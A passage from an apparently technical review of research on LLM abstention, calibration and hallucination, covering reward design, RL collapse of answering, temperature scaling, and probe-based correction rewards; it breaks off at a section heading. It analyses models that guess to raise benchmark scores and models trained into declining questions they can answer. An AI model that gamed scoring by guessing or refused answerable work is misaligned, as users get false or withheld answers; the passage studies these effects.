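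This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. The false answer thus came partly from the familiar name, which allowed the model to answer without knowing the fact.

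The circuit is only part of the explanation. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### Teaching the gate from examples

The simplest way to train such a gate is supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of answers and admissions of ignorance. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, built the mixture without using known correct answers. They had Llama 2 chat models answer trivia questions and took the lowest probability of any token in an answer as the model's confidence. They kept the model's answer as the training answer when confidence was high and replaced it with an admission of ignorance when confidence was low. They trained only the attention weights, hoping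 to avoid changing the facts in the feed-forward layers.

The 7-billion-parameter model had answered 45.2% of the TriviaQA test questions correctly. After training, it still gave 76.1% of those right answers. On the questions it had got wrong, it now declined or answered correctly 74.0% of the time. Per 100 questions, that is

right answers lost: 45.2 × 0.239 ≈ 11

errors removed: 54.8 × 0.740 ≈ 41

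or about 0.27 right answers lost for each error removed. Declining at random would have cost 45.2 ÷ 54.8 ≈ 0.82. The gate therefore draws on real information about what the model can answer. It also worked on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries absent from the training data, where it cost about 0.10 right answers per error against 0.20 for random declining.

### When answering pays

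Reinforcement learning lets developers set a price on each outcome instead. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −c and abstaining earns r. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = (1 + c)p − c

This exceeds r when

p > (r + c) ÷ (1 + c)

In the first of two settings, wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, so r = c = 0. The threshold is then 0, and the model should answer whenever it has some chance of being right. In the second, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores 0.3, so the threshold is 1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 by answering, which is less than 0.3, so it should abstain. At 70% it would average 0.4 and should answer.

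Most tests of language models use the first setting. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this is a main reason models still hallucinate after post-training. They imagine Model A, which admits uncertainty and never hallucinates, and Model B, which is the same except that it always guesses. Suppose both can answer 60 of 100 questions, and B guesses on the other 40 and gets 10% of them right. B scores 64 and A scores 60, although B has made 36 false statements. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, B would score 28 and A would still score 60. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the leading benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

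In practice, training mostly follows these incentives. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two models on Natural Questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Both stopped declining to answer. Qwen2.5-7B had declined 32.5% of questions before training, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B had declined only 6.0%, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it got many more questions right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that this kind of reward often increases wrong answers in domains other than the one used in training.

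### A sweep of abstention rewards

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining, r. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on medical questions with four answer options plus "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the confidence threshold for answering is (r + 1) ÷ 2. Each table cell shows the percentages of questions answered right, answered wrong and declined.

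| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At a reward of −0.5, the threshold equals the success rate of a blind guess among four options, and neither model ever declined. The models declined more often as the reward increased, as the formula predicts.

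At the highest reward, Qwen's right answers fell by 17.4 points and its errors by 17.0, so it lost about one right answer for each error removed. Declining at random would have lost 2.4 right answers per error. Some of the loss wasn't caused by abstention, since the run that never declined also got fewer questions right than the untrained model. Compared with that run, Qwen lost only 0.43 right answers per error removed. Granite at a reward of 0 lost 0.70, not much better than the 0.92 expected from random declining. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a difference of five points could easily be chance.

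Granite's last row does not fit the formula. At a reward of 0, the model answered 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right. If it could pick out the same questions at a reward of 0.3, answering them would still have scored higher on average than declining, yet it declined everything.

RL can also produce a model that never declines. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never declined before training, so RL had hardly any abstentions to reinforce. After RL with an abstention reward of −0.25, it got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and declined none. Before another RL run, Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After RL with an abstention reward of −0.5, this version declined 39% of the problems, but it got only 35% right and still got 26% wrong.

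### How a model stops answering questions it can answer

A mathematical account of such overshooting comes from Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. Let a model answer a question with probability a = sigmoid(v), where v is a gate score. If abstaining earns nothing, and training includes the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, the push on v is

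a(1 − a) × [ (1 + c)p − c − β(v − v₀) ]

The first two terms in the bracket are the average gain from answering. The last term pulls the gate score back towards its starting value v₀, with strength β.

This would work well if every question had its own gate score, but questions share the weights that set the gate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c = 4 and that the model is right 95% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 20% of the time on the hard half. Answering gains 5 × 0.95 − 4 = 0.75 on the easy half and 5 × 0.2 − 4 = −3 on the hard half. The average is negative, so a shared gate starts to close for both halves.

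As the gate closes, the factor a(1 − a) shrinks from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.00002 when it answers one question in 50,000. This factor multiplies everything in the bracket, so the reward for answering easy questions and the pull towards the starting point both weaken, and the gate stays shut for a very long time.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a training mixture in which always answering loses points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 other questions that it could answer reliably fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run that differed only in having no reward signal from the hard training questions.

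This is unusually direct evidence that only gating changed, because the same model still had the answers to the same questions. It does not show how often the problem arises in ordinary training, because the mixture was designed to produce it and the model had to choose between answering and declining with its first token. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then partly recovered after more than 6,000.

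Their remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, using a scoring rule that rewards accurate confidence. Developers apply the threshold for abstaining only after training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* likewise adds a score for stated confidence to the reward for correctness.

### Rewarding abstention only beyond the knowledge boundary

KARL keeps abstention in training but makes its reward depend on the question. It aims to follow the model's knowledge boundary, the line between questions the model can answer correctly and those it cannot. The model samples several answers to each question. If at least one is correct, correct answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

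The number of samples therefore sets the threshold. Take a group of n samples in which all the others are answers. An abstention earns 1 only if every other sample is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Ignoring the rescaling that the training algorithm applies, answering pays when

p > (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With eight samples, answering earns more reward on average than abstaining under KARL when the probability of being right is above about 0.20. With a fixed reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, that threshold is 0.50. Models trained with KARL therefore answer more often partly because their threshold is lower.

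Gao and colleagues also start with a stage in which half the data uses the plain reward for correct answers, so that the model learns to answer more questions before it learns to decline. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions were as follows:

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| RL, 1 for right answers and 0 otherwise | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
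| RL, fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

Compared with the untrained model, KARL cut the error rate by 38.6 percentage points with no net loss of right answers. Training with the plain reward raised right answers to 56.3%, and compared with that model, KARL lost one right answer for every two errors it removed. Abstention cancelled most of the gain in right answers from RL.

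KARL still looks better than the fixed reward when models are scored by right answers minus wrong ones, the measure that the fixed-reward model was trained on directly. KARL scores 26.0 and the fixed-reward model scores 23.4. The fixed-reward model was evidently declining questions that it should have answered.

The learned tendency to decline also transferred well to biomedical questions, where wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5% and right answers rose slightly. Supervised training on "I don't know" labels transferred much less well. On a multiple-choice science test, it made the same model decline 87.8% of the questions and cut right answers from 81.7% to 10.3%.

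### Fine-tuning that makes a model answer everything

Developers often fine-tune a finished assistant for a particular task, and this can stop it from declining questions. In the same experiments, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on Natural Questions took Qwen2.5-7B from declining 32.5% of questions to declining none. Right answers rose from 23.0% to 30.1%, and wrong answers from 44.5% to 69.9%. The model had begun to answer questions it used to decline, mostly wrongly, but had not become worse at answering overall.

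Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that a model can still recognize what it doesn't know after fine-tuning has made it less likely to say so. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and found that it admitted ignorance much less often on a benchmark called FalseQA. They offer three kinds of evidence that the training damaged only the expression of ignorance.

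A linear probe on the fine-tuned model's activations could separate answerable from unanswerable FalseQA questions. A probe fitted to the model before fine-tuning also worked on the fine-tuned model without refitting, so fine-tuning had not removed this distinction or much changed how the model represents it.

Second, the model relearned quickly. Its honesty score recovered substantially within about 60 gradient steps of training on "I don't know" examples.

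For the third, they repaired the model by resetting some of its weights. They estimated how much each neuron (here, a row of a weight matrix) mattered to a task by the average squared slope of the loss with respect to its weights. They then ranked neurons by

priority = importance for honesty × log(importance for honesty ÷ importance for HotpotQA)

This favors neurons that matter for admitting ignorance but less for the new task. They chose the top half in each layer, kept only the 40% of layers where fine-tuning had changed those neurons most, and restored those neurons' original weights. They then adjusted the restored weights to bring activations on the honesty examples closer to the original model's. The whole procedure needed 256 examples.

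Two measures of the result lead to different conclusions. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. The refusal gap is the percentage of unanswerable questions the model declines minus the percentage of answerable ones it declines.

| Measure | Fine-tuned on HotpotQA | Then retrained on "I don't know" | Then reset and adjusted instead |
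|---|---|---|---|
| F1, average of five benchmarks | 52.0 | 70.6 | 72.8 |
| Refusal gap, average | 31.1 | 33.4 | 42.6 |
| F1, FalseQA | 56.5 | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| Refusal gap, FalseQA | 23.3 | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| HotpotQA accuracy | 30.7 | 27.1 | 30.3 |

Fine-tuning had not eliminated admissions of ignorance, since the gap was still about 50 points on two of the five benchmarks before any repair. Retraining raised the average F1 by almost 19 points but the gap by only 2, so the model mainly became more willing to decline in general. Declining more often can raise F1 by itself. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines every question has an F1 of 66.7 and a gap of 0. On FalseQA, both repaired models were less than two points above that F1, and both had a smaller gap than before the repair.

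### Was only expression damaged?

The meaning of the probe result depends heavily on what FalseQA contains. Its unanswerable questions, such as "Why do goldfish build their nests in oak trees?", rest on false premises. A probe could separate these from ordinary questions by detecting an odd combination of words or ideas. That differs from detecting that the model lacks a particular fact, such as the birthplace of a minor engineer, because nothing in the question's form shows that the fact is missing. The probes show that fine-tuning preserved a distinction between sensible and faulty questions, but not whether it also preserved a sign of missing facts. The latents that Ferrando and colleagues found would be a better place to look for that sign.

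A model may retain a sign of its ignorance after fine-tuning but no longer use it. The four benchmarks on which the reset widened the gap provide some evidence on this point, since the repaired model became better at choosing what to decline. But the repair restores weights from before fine-tuning, so if fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to recognize what it doesn't know, the repair could have restored that ability as well as its expression.

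The repair changes 20% of the model's parameters, so it is also less selective than talk of particular neurons suggests. Shi and colleagues tested the repair's parts separately.

| Repair after HotpotQA fine-tuning | Average F1 | Average refusal gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 31.1 |
| Random neurons, reset only | 54.2 | 23.0 |
| Chosen neurons, reset only | 66.0 | 33.1 |
| Random neurons, reset and adjusted | 65.4 | 36.3 |
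| Chosen neurons, reset and adjusted | 72.8 | 42.6 |

Choosing the neurons clearly helps, but without the final adjustment, resetting the chosen neurons widened the gap by only 2 points, less than resetting random neurons with the adjustment did. After fine-tuning on medical questions instead of HotpotQA, resetting the chosen neurons alone widened the gap more, from about 35 points to 42. The evidence that a distinct set of neurons controls whether a model expresses ignorance is therefore mixed.

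Fast relearning is suggestive, but 60 steps may be enough to teach a simple rule from scratch, such as declining questions with strange premises. The speed would be stronger evidence if a model that had never learned to decline took much longer under the same training. The small change in the average gap after full retraining fits the expression account, which predicts a shift in how readily the model answers. It would also fit lasting, partial damage to the model's ability to recognize what it doesn't know.

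Damage to expression is still most likely the main cause. HotpotQA always supplies an answer, so training on it rewards answering whether or not the model knows the facts, and in the Qwen results the number of right answers rises while abstention disappears. However, fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model lose answers it had, and none of the three tests rules out some such loss here.

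Preventing the damage is difficult. When Shi and colleagues mixed "I don't know" examples into the HotpotQA training from the start, the average gap fell to about 6 points. The model learned to decline, but it declined answerable questions almost as often as unanswerable ones.

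## Confidence before and after training

A model needs some estimate of its own uncertainty to decline questions it is likely to get wrong. Post-training often leaves models overconfident. It could raise a model's confidence in every answer while still ranking doubtful answers below more reliable ones, or it could make that ranking unreliable. A simple formula can correct only the first problem.

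### Scale and order

A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary of how far a model falls short of this is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

Perfect calibration gives 0. In the table below, three invented models each answer 400 two-option questions, split into bins of 100. Each cell gives the average confidence, then the share of correct answers.

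| Bin | Calibrated | Sharpened | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.89 / 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.75 |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The sharpened model's gaps are 0.13, 0.19, 0.17 and 0.10, which average 0.15. AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It depends only on that ranking, so sharpening leaves it unchanged. The shuffled model has almost the same ECE as the sharpened one, but its confidence is useless for finding errors.

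A low ECE can mislead too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If the shuffled model always reported a confidence of 0.75, its overall accuracy, its ECE would be 0 but its AUROC would still be 0.50.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on both the scale and the order of the confidence values, so it can't show which of them changed. The calibrated model scores 0.175. The sharpened model scores 0.198, which is worse than the 0.188 for a model that always reports 0.75, even though the sharpened model's confidence is more informative than a constant.

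### Three kinds of confidence

Token probability is the most direct measure of a model's confidence. It works well when the answer is a single letter, but in free text the model splits probability between phrasings of the same answer. If a model gives "Paris" 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.2, no single phrasing reflects its total confidence of 0.9. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the model whether its answer is correct and reading the probability of "Yes".

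Measuring agreement among repeated samples, which Tian and colleagues used to rank biographies, also avoids this problem, as long as answers with the same meaning are counted as the same answer.

The model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure". Users see these statements, and training can shape them separately from the model's token probabilities. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) scored answers with an open reward model, which gave plain answers an average of 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A model trained on such rewards would learn to stop hedging, whatever its token probabilities were.

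### What one temperature can repair

In 2023, OpenAI published calibration curves for GPT-4 on part of the MMLU exam. The base model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, and the post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074. These figures cover the probabilities of all four options, so they aren't comparable with an ECE for chosen answers only. Published comparisons of base and post-trained models have become rare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

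A year before the GPT-4 figures, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had found that this kind of damage can be largely reversible. Their model, trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, looked badly miscalibrated. Adjusting its probabilities with a single temperature, T = 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three separate evaluations. The adjustment replaces each option's probability p with

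p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of the same quantity over all options)

With two options, this divides the log odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), by T. A confidence of 0.60 has log odds of 0.41, and multiplying by 2.5 gives 1.01, which is a confidence of 0.73. Each confidence in the sharpened column of the table comes from multiplying the calibrated log odds by 2.5 in this way, so a temperature of 2.5 exactly restores the calibrated confidences and brings the ECE back to 0. The same temperature leaves the shuffled model with an ECE of 0.10, and no temperature gets it below about 0.09.

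Temperature scaling can correct the model's confidence only if training has preserved the ranking of answers by confidence. When there are two options, a temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5 without changing that ranking. So if high-confidence answers are right more often after scaling, they were also right more often before it.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how a few answers rank by confidence. Suppose the leading option on one question has 0.60 and three others share the rest equally, while on another question two options have 0.55 and 0.45. At T = 2.5 the leading confidences become 0.38 and 0.52, which reverses their order. So if temperature scaling restores calibration on multiple-choice questions, that is strong evidence, but not proof, that training preserved the confidence ranking across questions.

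Changing the temperature never changes which option a model ranks first, so sharpening can make a model overconfident without changing its stored facts or preferred answers. Sharpening does change which answers a fixed confidence cutoff withholds. A cutoff of 0.65 would withhold the first bin of the calibrated model's answers but none of the sharpened model's.

Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive RL might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix. Xie, Chen and colleagues found in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) that the distortion varies, so they trained a small component to predict a separate temperature for each token. This improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. A single temperature therefore corrects only part of the distortion, but the model's own features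 contain enough information to correct more of it.

The internal cause of the sharpening is unclear. Du and colleagues found that entropy neurons, which affect how spread out the output probabilities are, do not explain the change in confidence.

### Why pre-training calibrates meanings

A pre-trained model's confidence in whole answers often matches its accuracy, although pre-training rewards it for predicting only the next token. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They measure semantic calibration by grouping sampled answers by meaning and comparing the largest group's share of the samples with how often that group is right.

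Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its leading answer, in all phrasings, for a set of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. The part of the training loss that depends on this confidence is

−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If the model scales down the probability of every phrasing of the leading answer so that they total 60%, the training loss (cross-entropy, or minus the log of the probability given to the correct text) falls to 0.673. The loss therefore favours the right confidence in each meaning, even though nothing in training groups answers by meaning.

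Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. The rest of their argument is less certain. They assume that pre-training finds any improvement that is easy to learn, and that this adjustment is easy to learn when the model can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to give each answer. To test this, they trained small add-ons to predict the answers of Qwen2.5 base models from the question alone. The models were better calibrated where the add-ons predicted well.

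Reinforcement learning has no such tendency. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B otherwise earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that always gives A earns 0.60. Maximising reward therefore pushes agreement among the model's answers towards 100%, even though only 60% of them are right. A penalty for moving away from a reference model limits this effect but doesn't train the model to match its confidence to its accuracy.

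### What the comparisons found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, drawing 50 samples per question. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

Step-by-step reasoning also left models miscalibrated on mathematics, even base models, but in this case they were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, although many individual samples gave a different one. This fits the theory, since a model can't predict an answer in advance if it still has to work it out.

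The closest comparison of training methods used three models descended from Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences with DPO. This result is consistent with the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pre-training. But DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL on a model's own samples.

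Results from longer answers are partly different. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on science and mathematics questions. Many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one option, and their stated confidence clustered at a few high values. Yet agreement among sampled answers remained well calibrated, even in post-trained models that reasoned at length.

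The method may explain some of the disagreement. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect and measured agreement on those judgments. Most options are wrong, and many may be easy to reject. Training recipes also matter. The token probabilities of the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models were about as well calibrated as those of their base models, or better, while gpt-oss and Magistral put nearly all the probability on one option.

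Neither study separates the effect of order from that of scale, but a third comes close. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) took Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through RL, and trained it further in three ways on the same data. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label, or of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer, and averaged the results over seven tasks.

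| Further training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| RL | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Further RL left the order unchanged and slightly lowered ECE, and DPO weakened the order a little, although their abstract describes both as degrading the reliability of confidence. Supervised training improved both order and scale, but its data included questions about whether an answer was correct, so it taught the model to judge answers as well as undoing the sharpening.

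In their retrieval test, the starting model's confidence was usually extreme. On TriviaQA without documents, only about 6% of its answers had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9. After supervised training, about 82% did. The starting model still had an AUROC of 0.829 on this task, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

Measuring agreement among samples would have missed much of that order. Answers with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 will both usually appear in all 50 of 50 samples, so the samples may not show a ranking that remains in the token probabilities.

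### Rewarding honest confidence

RL can also train confidence directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* has the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and pays

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model earns most by reporting its true chance of being right. That makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The first term grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

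Not every proper scoring rule would work here. With a logarithmic score, an answer honestly given with 50% confidence would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer the model is certain is wrong, given with 0% confidence, would receive 0.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on a version of HotpotQA that supplies paragraphs but sometimes leaves out the relevant ones. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the method on mathematics with two models. In the table, "ordinary RL" rewards only correct answers, and each cell gives AUROC / ECE.

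| Model and test | Base, stated | Ordinary RL, stated | Ordinary RL, token probability | Scoring-rule RL, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.72 / 0.36 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| The same, six other datasets | 0.54 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.68 / 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.22 |
| The same, other subjects | 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.47 | 0.54 / 0.20 |
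| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.66 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.16 |
| The same, other subjects | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.66 / 0.22 |

ECE fell sharply in every row. But on the kind of question used in training, stated confidence ranked answers no better than the token probabilities did after ordinary RL. The scoring rule seems mainly to have taught the model to state an existing signal on the right scale.

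On other questions, stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better than ordinary RL's token probabilities did. For Qwen3-8B, the base model's stated confidence was already almost as good (0.65, compared with 0.66 after training with the scoring rule), so the scoring rule preserved an ability that ordinary RL damaged. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA, the rise to 0.68 looks more like a real improvement in separating correct from incorrect answers.

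Lee and Lee also had the model state its confidence in the reasoning behind its answer. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose further, to 0.83 on mathematics and 0.69 elsewhere. Because of their extra penalties, the reward is no longer strictly proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model that is right half the time gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.40. In models that tend to be overconfident, lowering stated confidence could reduce ECE by itself, so the rise in AUROC is better evidence that the method adds information.

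Supervised training can also change the order and scale of a model's confidence scores separately. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to express confidence and tested it on a difficult multiple-choice exam. Training on questions from the same exam improved both AUROC (from 0.52 to 0.68) and ECE (from 0.61 to 0.05). Training on trivia cut ECE to 0.20 but moved AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.55, so its effect was almost entirely to rescale the confidence scores. Training the model only to compare its confidence between questions raised AUROC to 0.60 but left ECE at 0.60.

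### Telling rescaling from loss

After post-training, token probabilities still mostly rank answers to familiar kinds of question by how likely they are to be correct, but the values no longer match actual accuracy. Stated confidence is more fragile because ordinary RL doesn't reward the model for keeping it informative. The clearest loss is in Qwen3-8B on subjects outside its training, where ordinary RL left both stated confidence and token probability worse at ranking answers than the base model's stated confidence. Some other internal signal could still hold the information that these two measures lost.

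ECE alone can't detect such a loss, but comparing AUROC before and after training can. Refitting a temperature then shows how much of the remaining calibration error comes from the scale of the model's confidence. AUROC can be misleading, though, when training changes the answers. If a model learns to correct the errors it was already unsure about, only its confident errors remain, and AUROC can fall even though its confidence in every other answer is unchanged. Having both versions of the model rate the same set of answers would avoid this.

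## Rewarding a model with its own hallucination probe

Newman and colleagues used a probe to choose training text, but a probe's score can also serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, tried this in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a post-trained model from Google.

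The main attraction of using the model's own probe is its low cost. RL requires a grade for every sampled response, and checking facts on the web is slow and expensive. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that checking the same responses with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, would have cost $344,000 in search fees alone.

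### From a flagged claim to a reward

Prasad and colleagues trained four probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. Gemini used web search to check about five million claims in Gemma's answers to 21,000 prompts on subjects such as biology, law and history. It rated 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and could not determine whether the rest were supported. It also graded more than 600,000 of Gemma's attempts to correct or withdraw unsupported claims. The probes are small attention networks that combine information from many tokens, so they are more flexible than a single truthfulness direction.

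Each round of training then runs as follows:

1. The model in training writes a long answer.
2. A frozen copy of the original model processes the answer. One probe on the copy's activations finds the factual claims, and another estimates the probability that each is false. Claims that score at least 0.7 go forward.
3. In a separate prompt, the model in training sees a flagged claim, chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage that does so.
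4. The frozen copy processes this passage, and a third or fourth probe estimates the probability that the correction or retraction succeeds.
5. RL compares 32 such passages for the same claim and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

A correction succeeds only if it addresses the error and replaces it with something true. A retraction only has to identify what it withdraws, which is easier, so the reward favours corrections:

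correction reward = P(correction succeeds)

retraction reward = 0.65 × [ P(retraction succeeds) − λ ]

λ starts at 0 and rises when retractions exceed 40% of the total. At λ = 0, a retraction with a 0.9 chance of success earns a reward of about 0.59, so a correction earns more only if its chance of success is above 0.59. At λ = 0.3, the same retraction earns 0.39, and less certain corrections become worthwhile. The frozen copy also judges each passage in words, and illegible or vague passages receive no reward or a small penalty. Maintaining a claim always earns 0.

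RL rewards only these short passages, not the long answers around them, so any improvement in ordinary answers is a side effect of learning to correct mistakes.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that their full system reduces hallucinations by 58% on 999 held-out prompts. Its probes monitor the answer as the model writes it. When they flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible responses, the reward probes help pick one, and the software inserts it after the claim. The model then continues writing with the correction in its context. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

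| | False claims per answer | Share of the original false claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, ordinary answers | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after crediting successful corrections | 7.4 | 13 points |

In the last row, the inserted passages resolve about 3.1 of the 9.6 false claims still in the text. They also wrongly challenge 0.9 true claims, which are subtracted to give a net gain of 2.2. The resolved claims stay in the text, followed by a correction or retraction. Only about 1.2 of the 3.1 are followed by the right fact.

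The first 10 points of the reduction are the most direct evidence of whether training changed the model, because they involve no monitor or inserted text. The next 35 can't come from new stored facts, because the same trained weights produce 15.8 false claims without the insertions and 9.6 with them. When the model sees its own mistakes corrected, it states fewer falsehoods later in the same answer. The corrections also make it write less, about 59 claims instead of 63, which could explain some of the drop from 15.8 to 9.6 but not all of it.

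More than half of this improvement comes from the monitoring system alone, without any RL. Goodfire's article on the same work, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserted corrections gave the original model an in-context reduction of about 25 points. With one response per flagged claim and no selection among samples, the published counts imply a total reduction of 31% for the original model and 57% for the trained one.

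The monitor also limits what the system can fix. With insertions, its precision is 0.85, so 85 of every 100 claims it flags are false. Its recall is 0.56, so it catches 56 of every 100 false claims. Of those 56, the model corrects about 12, retracts about 20 and mishandles the other 24.

Supervised fine-tuning on the reward probes' training data did less well. The total reduction with insertions was 39%, and ordinary answers did not improve. This suggests that RL was responsible for the 10 points. However, Prasad and colleagues evaluated only one supervised run and say they trained on the probes' entire data sets, in which only 15% of the corrections had succeeded. If the failed corrections were among the training examples, the comparison was weak.

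### What changed in ordinary answers

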